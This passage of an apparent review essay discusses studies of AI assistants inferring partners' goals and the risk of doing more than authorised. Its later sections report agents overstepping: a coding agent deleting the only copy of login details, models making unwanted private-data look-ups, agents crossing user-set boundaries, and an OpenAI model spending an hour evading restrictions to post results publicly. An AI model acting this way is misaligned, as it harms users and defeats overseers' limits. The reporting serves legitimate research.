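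*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the live studies, concerns that last question. People made burgers with an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The person and the agent shared a ring-shaped kitchen with narrow aisles and had to fill orders before they expired. A burger added 15 to 25 points to the score, and a missed order or a wrong burger subtracted 10.

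The agent came in two versions. In both, fixed rules handled routine cooking, and the language model could set new priorities. One version also had a theory-of-mind module, which read the history every 75 time steps in a 500-step game and wrote a short note on the person's habits and how the agent should adjust. In one sample note, the module wrote that the person seemed to do the most urgent orders first and liked to start with the bread. This kind of inference is looser than the one in CLIPS because it doesn't use probabilities.

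Each person played three games with each version without knowing which was which. The researchers also divided people into four groups according to who could send messages. They recruited 80 participants and kept the data from 68, excluding people who had missing data or hadn't really taken part. The table gives the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | People | Without the module | With the module |
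|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Averaged over all 68 people, the module lowered the score by about 0.2 points, a negligible amount. However, using only the best of three games could hide a difference in how consistently the pairs played.

According to the paper, the agent's theory-of-mind ability "does not significantly impact team performance", but it did change people's impressions. They agreed more strongly with "I feel the agent understands me" after playing with the version that had the module (p < 0.001), by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect on "I understand the agent" was about half that size. Yet the discussion section reports that people could not accurately identify which agent understood them better. That is hard to reconcile with the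 ratings unless the difference was too slight for most people to recognise.

Before recruiting anyone, Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with a rule-based partner. The average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it. The paper calls this improvement significant, but each version played only ten games with the rule-based partner, and the scores varied a lot. A standard t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.12. The module may not have raised scores with either kind of partner, so there may be no difference between rule-based and human partners to explain, for example by people adapting to the agent and leaving the module less to fix.

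The experiment provided little evidence about unclear instructions, because most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game. They sent messages by clicking buttons such as "We need bread", which doesn't specify which burger the bread is for or who should fetch it. They said messages added to their workload, and they watched what the agent did instead. A question can therefore be a much greater burden in a real-time task than the two steps assumed in the puzzle with the red doors, because reading and answering it interrupts whatever the person is doing.

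### When the partner reopens a decision

In a game without time pressure, the task can consist entirely of talking. *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller, 2025) introduced Traveling Adventurers, a two-player version of the travelling salesman problem, in which players look for the best route through a set of places. Neither player has all the information needed to judge a route, so they have to share what they know and agree on a route.

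An agent that relied only on prompting GPT-4o tended to lose track of what its partner knew. The researchers therefore built a hybrid that uses the language model for conversation and ordinary code to track the state of the game and what the players have established. When the hybrid played with a copy of itself, the pair reached a correct solution in 98% of games and the best possible one in 45%.

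When playing with people, the hybrid found the best solution in only 20% of games and scored 90 or more in 32%. The baseline agent found the best solution in 10% and scored 90 or more in 26%. Each agent played 50 games with people, so the hybrid found the best solution in ten games and the baseline in five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the drop from 45% to 20% probably comes from how the hybrid handles agreement. The record that it uses to keep track of the conversation doesn't let it reopen a step once the players have settled it. This would rarely matter in a game between two copies that both treat a settled step as final. But a person who has just learned something new about the route has a good reason to reconsider an earlier choice.

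However, we can't attribute the whole drop to the agent. Finding the best route is hard, and two people might also miss it in most games. The study included no games between two people, which Jeknić and colleagues name as a limitation, so we can't tell whether 20% is poor.

### Inferring a goal the partner keeps private

The pilot study *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to the goal inference in the key puzzles. Five graduate students built a block structure with a robot arm. The person and the robot each had a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. They took turns placing or removing blocks and could talk, and they succeeded if the structure matched both pictures.

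The robot's programs used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model chosen for speed and cost. To infer the person's picture, the robot worked as follows:

1. It started with four possible pictures and gave each a probability of 25%. Three of these could actually be assigned to a participant, and the fourth was a decoy.
2. For each picture, the language model predicted what somebody with that goal would do.
3. It compared the predictions with what the person had done and raised the probability of the pictures that fitted best.

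This is inverse planning with a language model's predictions in place of a calculated plan. The robot updated its beliefs every second step, and the task took only about five steps, so each person's game included just two updates. The average probability of the true picture rose after each update. The researchers also wanted to examine how conversation changed the robot's beliefs, but they reported only the combined effect of actions and words, so the pilot can't show how much the robot learned from what people said.

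Each participant also worked with two other versions of the robot. One used the same language model without the goal inference. The other had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), practising with another program of the same kind.

| Robot's program | Average steps | People who finished | Trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
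| Language model without it | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The average trust score before the experiment was 68.6. The difference between the two language model versions totals six steps across all five people, so one confusing game could account for it. The robot could also plausibly succeed without inferring the person's picture, since the person could take care of that side of the structure and object if the robot spoiled it.

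Four people paired with a reinforcement learning program gave up in frustration after 8 to 14 steps. In simulation, two reinforcement learning programs playing together had finished all ten games in five steps each, while two language model programs had finished six out of ten within the 15-step limit and taken 12 steps on average. Anyone choosing between the two approaches from these simulations would have picked reinforcement learning, even though most people gave up on it.

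The two reinforcement learning programs had probably learned habits that suited each other, and people didn't share those habits. The language model robots may have done better with people because people could explain themselves and fix the robots' mistakes. Mangalindan and colleagues didn't record how often people did this, so some of the robots' success may be due to their human partners.

### Deciding who should move

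An assistant that works with a live partner also has to decide which of them should do what. Li, Liu and colleagues studied this in 5-by-5 mazes in *Who Takes the Lead?* (October 2026). The model and a person each had a figure in the maze, and the team won as soon as either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn. The model chose whether to move its own figure or give the person the turn, with or without a suggested direction.

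The researchers first tested each model alone on 50 mazes. They then varied who started closer to the target and recorded whether the model's first decision was to involve the person. The last three columns each cover 40 games per model.

| Model | Solo mazes finished | Person involved: model closer | Person involved: equal distance | Person involved: person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 50 of 50 | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
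| Qwen 3.8 27B | 49 of 50 | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 50 of 50 | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 11 of 50 | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

In the solo test, GPT 5.6 Sol took the shortest route through every maze, so when it moved its own figure from an equal distance, it was making a sound choice and not ignoring its partner. Command R often sent the person requests to move, but these were least common when the model was closer and most common when the distances were equal, so they don't seem to be a response to who was better placed.

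Even so, this experiment tests how players divide up work, not how well a model interprets instructions. Both players had the same target, so the model had no goal to infer, and the person gave no instructions. Whenever a model involved the person on its first decision, it guided them by suggesting a direction. That was reasonable, because the model had a full description of the maze and the person could see only the cells nearby.

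The four human players were also authors of the paper, so they knew what the experiment was about. Each played 120 games on the same ten mazes and may have remembered the routes. This doesn't affect the 82.5% figure, because the model makes its first decision before the person has done anything. For the same reason, a scripted partner could have produced the same figure. The figure is based on 40 first decisions, four on each of the ten mazes, which are less informative than 40 independent decisions would be. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 100%.

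The results for whole games depend more on the live partner. When the person started closer, GPT 5.6 Sol gave them 95% of the turns on average, and the team took 5.45 turns, when the ideal was five. Teams with Command R finished only 17.5% of games when the model started closer and 45% when the person did. People could reject Command R's directions but couldn't claim a turn it hadn't given them, so the rules limited how much they could make up for a weak assistant.

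### The missing human assistant

Studies of live play so far suggest that success with a simulated partner may not carry over to people. The hybrid in Traveling Adventurers found the best route less than half as often with people as with a copy of itself, and the robots in the building task ranked in a different order with people than with simulated partners. These studies provide very little evidence about unclear instructions, because people in the kitchen task hardly sent any, the model gave the directions in the maze task, and the building study doesn't separate what people said from what they did.

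None of these studies includes a human assistant as a control. Two people might have scored 150 or 250 in the kitchen, and without knowing their score, it is hard to judge how good a partner the agent was. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026), which uses a colour-matching task in a shared grid, also sets out to study agent-agent and human-agent pairs. The scripted comparisons do put people in the assistant's role, but they have no live principal.

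A direct test would have one person play the principal in Doors, Keys and Gems and type instructions freely to an assistant, either a language model or a second person at another computer. The principal shouldn't know which, so the researchers would have to match the model's and the person's response times. They could compare how many steps each pair took, how often the principal had to correct the assistant, and whether the principal's instructions became more explicit over time. The last measure would help show whether the assistant had learned to understand the principal or the principal had learned to spell everything out.

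Such a test would need far more people than the maze or building studies had. The best scores in the kitchen had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, which is less than the value of one burger, would require roughly 100 pairs with a human assistant and 100 with a language model. Having each principal play with both kinds of assistant would reduce that number, but habits learned with the first partner could carry over to the second.

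## How far can an assistant that infers instructions be relied on?

Each grid puzzle ends after one instruction, but most real jobs involve several, and a single misreading can spoil the result. With the seven-example prompt, GPT-4o named the right gem in 85% of Saad and colleagues' scenarios, compared with 80% for people. If an assistant had to get five such instructions right in a row, with independent errors and nobody correcting it, it would succeed about 44% of the time at GPT-4o's rate (0.85⁵) and about 33% at the human rate (0.80⁵).

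### From one instruction to five

These figures are rough because GPT-4o attempted only 20 scenarios. The 95% confidence interval around its 85% accuracy runs from about 64% to 95%, so its chance of getting five instructions in a row right could be from about 11% to 76%. An assistant would need to be right about 98% of the time to follow five instructions in a row correctly nine times out of ten.

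The figures also depend on what counts as success. Saad and colleagues checked whether each assistant's whole plan, including the principal's next steps, was in the right order. GPT-4o passed this check in 75% of scenarios and people in 71%. At those rates, GPT-4o would pass five scenarios in a row 24% of the time, and people 18%. The check is probably too harsh, since some participants chose the right key or door and failed only because they didn't mention what the principal would do next.

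A live principal can improve the odds by catching mistakes. If a is the assistant's accuracy and f is the share of its mistakes that the principal notices and fixes, the chance of getting through n instructions is:

```
(a + (1 − a) × f)ⁿ
```

| Share of mistakes fixed | Five in a row at 85% | Five in a row at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 33% |
| Half | 68% | 59% |
| Four in five | 86% | 82% |

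Fixing an assistant's mistakes takes effort. In the puzzles that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, a simulated principal put in 52% to 58% more effort with a literal listener as a partner than with CLIPS. Some mistakes, such as using the only blue key on the wrong door, can't be fixed.

### Mistakes that come in groups

Between 56% and 93% of Saad and colleagues' participants identified the right goal, depending on the scenario. In the hardest scenario, the principal walks towards a blue key and asks for "the red key". There are two red keys, one of them locked behind a blue door, and some participants tried to fetch the locked one. If errors were independent, which they probably aren't, a person would interpret five instructions in a row correctly about 6% of the time if all were as hard as that one, and about 70% of the time if all were as easy as the easiest.

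Errors that cluster together don't necessarily lower the share of jobs that go perfectly. If every job consisted of five equally difficult instructions, an average of about 38% of jobs across the 20 scenarios would go perfectly, slightly more than if easy and hard instructions were mixed at random. But the failures would be concentrated in particular jobs or among particular people. An assistant could average 85% by always understanding most of the people who instruct it and never understanding the rest.

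Accuracy may also fall as a job goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs and had to be trained specifically to remember them. If an assistant's accuracy started at 85% and dropped by five percentage points with each instruction, it would get all of the first five instructions right only 23% of the time.

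A second assistant is less useful as a check on the first if it makes the same mistakes. Two assistants that are each wrong 15% of the time would both be wrong on about 2% of instructions if their errors were independent, but on 15% if their errors always coincided. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that could look up private data for a user. When two models made unnecessary look-ups, the overlap between their choices averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model had only six tools to choose from, so some of that overlap is due to chance.

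### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

When Saad and colleagues scored the help that people and models chose in *Theory of Mind in Action*, they counted each wrong or unnecessary action once, whatever its consequences, so picking up a spare key counted as much as losing the gem for good.

An assistant can therefore be more accurate and still less helpful. Suppose one assistant gets 15% of instructions wrong and each mistake wastes 4 steps, for an average of 0.6 wasted steps per instruction. Another gets only 5% wrong, but each mistake wastes 40 steps, for an average of 2.

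A test that checks only whether an agent completed its task can miss damage the agent caused. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless jobs that could be completed without overstepping. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, including two junk files and the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. The automatic check recorded a success because the junk was gone.

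### The second key

In the red-key scene, a good assistant fetches a yellow key that the principal never mentioned. When the assistant is handling someone's bank account or medical records, the same habit can mean doing more than the user authorised. Zhang and colleagues describe the choice as a comparison between two costs. An assistant should do something extra when:

```
p > C / (O + C)
```

Here p is the probability that the extra action is needed, O is the number of steps lost by leaving it out when it is needed, and C is the number lost by doing it when it isn't. Bringing the yellow key adds 2 steps to the same trip (C), while a separate trip for it would take 16 further steps (O), so the assistant should bring the key if there is more than an 11% chance that the principal needs it. If the extra item were instead a private record, and reading it needlessly did harm equivalent to another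 50 steps, the threshold would rise to 76%.

The models in *OverAct* behaved as if their threshold were low. Zhang and colleagues gave them 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare. The models made almost no unnecessary look-ups when a request was precise, but they made 2.7 times as many look-ups as the task required when it was vague. For example, a model asked to check a balance might also retrieve the user's transaction history.

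Unlike the grid puzzles, this test counts a look-up as necessary only if the user's words directly require it. By that standard, the yellow key would count as a mistake. The vague requests were also reworded from precise ones and kept the same list of necessary look-ups, even though someone who asks a vague question may want a broader answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people judge 340 of the extra look-ups. The judges considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. Even for vague requests, they considered 64% unwanted.

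The case for inferring by default is that an assistant that won't fill gaps in instructions will leave people stuck or keep interrupting them. In the grid, an assistant also has little reason to hold back, since the players share a goal and nobody else owns the keys. Restraint can also come with failures. Of the seven models, DeepSeek-v3 made the fewest unnecessary look-ups but also missed necessary ones most often.

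The case for doing only what the user authorised is that some wrong guesses are hard to notice and harm people who had no say in them. For example, a patient may never learn that an assistant read their file, whereas a user soon notices a missing key. Also, predicting with 95% certainty that someone would agree is not the same as having their permission.

An assistant doesn't need to infer a boundary that the user has stated, but it may still cross it. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents computer security tasks that they could complete only by crossing a boundary the user had set. Depending on the model, the agents crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs.

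An assistant can combine the two defaults by separating what the principal wants from what the assistant is allowed to do. It can infer freely within its permissions and ask before going beyond them. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models an exact list of permitted tools, unnecessary look-ups almost disappeared and the models still made 95% of the necessary ones. But when the list included extra tools, the models used more of them, roughly in proportion to their number. The method works well only if somebody knows exactly what the task requires, and a person who gives an unclear instruction often hasn't worked that out.

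Less exact statements of what is allowed can still help. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on 76 scenarios with and without a passage stating what the user had agreed to. Depending on the model, the agent overstepped in 0% to 4% of runs with the passage and 16% to 21% without it. In a more varied set of scenarios, tested with one of those models, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

### Ways to limit the damage

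An assistant can limit the damage from a wrong guess by choosing help that suits several goals, as CLIPS does when it opens the door to both plausible gems. This is harder to do outside the grid. Opening that door is one action that serves both goals, but looking up a customer's balance, transactions and cards in case they want any of them takes three actions, and the customer may object to the lookups they didn't want.

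The assistant can also choose actions that are easy to undo. In the grid, it can hand the principal a key instead of opening a door, and let the principal decide which door to open. Suppose this takes three extra steps, and opening the wrong door is as bad as taking 100 extra steps. Handing over the key is better unless the assistant is more than 97% sure which door is right.

No study seems to directly test a preference for reversible actions. The closest evidence comes from Qu and colleagues' main test of 500 scenarios. OpenHands, a coding agent that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, while three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands also completed about 75% of its tasks, compared with 70% to 74% for the others, so its caution doesn't seem to have made it less useful. However, the products differ in other ways,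 and the OpenHands results leave out runs that timed out. The automatic check also somewhat overstated how often the agents overstepped. In a sample of 50 runs reviewed by hand, about a quarter of those it had flagged were false alarms.

In *OverAct*, having models restate the user's goal before acting did not reduce unnecessary look-ups. They made 1.74 look-ups for every necessary one, compared with about 1.72 without this step. In a separate test on the less precise requests, having the models justify each planned look-up raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42. Having them instead remove look-ups that the request didn't justify lowered it to 1.74. Doing both lowered it to 1.68, but the share of necessary look-ups they made fell from 94% to 89%.

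In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, nobody read these restatements before the models acted. The experiment therefore doesn't count against having an assistant say "I think you want the gem at the bottom left" and then pause so the principal can object.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a case from internal tests of a model built for very long tasks. The model had instructions to post its results only to an internal messaging channel. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to a public website, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way around restrictions that should have prevented this. Earlier models gave up on the public submission when they met the restrictions, so they looked safer partly because they were less persistent.

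The original instruction was clear, so better inference about unclear wording wouldn't have solved the problem. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it further. It also added a monitor that can stop a session and alert the user, which raises the share of mistakes that someone can catch in time. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since it restored limited access several weeks before the report, but it doesn't publish error rates.

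In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Neither account gives figures for either change. The OpenHands results suggest that an agent can sometimes finish more tasks without overstepping more.

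No published study seems to connect scores on grid puzzles with this kind of behaviour. A model could infer every principal's goal correctly and still exceed its authority in other tasks, because the puzzles reward extra help and nothing in them is off limits to the assistant. Researchers could add a limit by giving some keys to a third player and telling the assistant not to take them, even when one would open the quickest route to the gem. Testing the same models on these puzzles and on realistic tasks would show whether the models best at inferring missing instructions are also the most likely to overstep.
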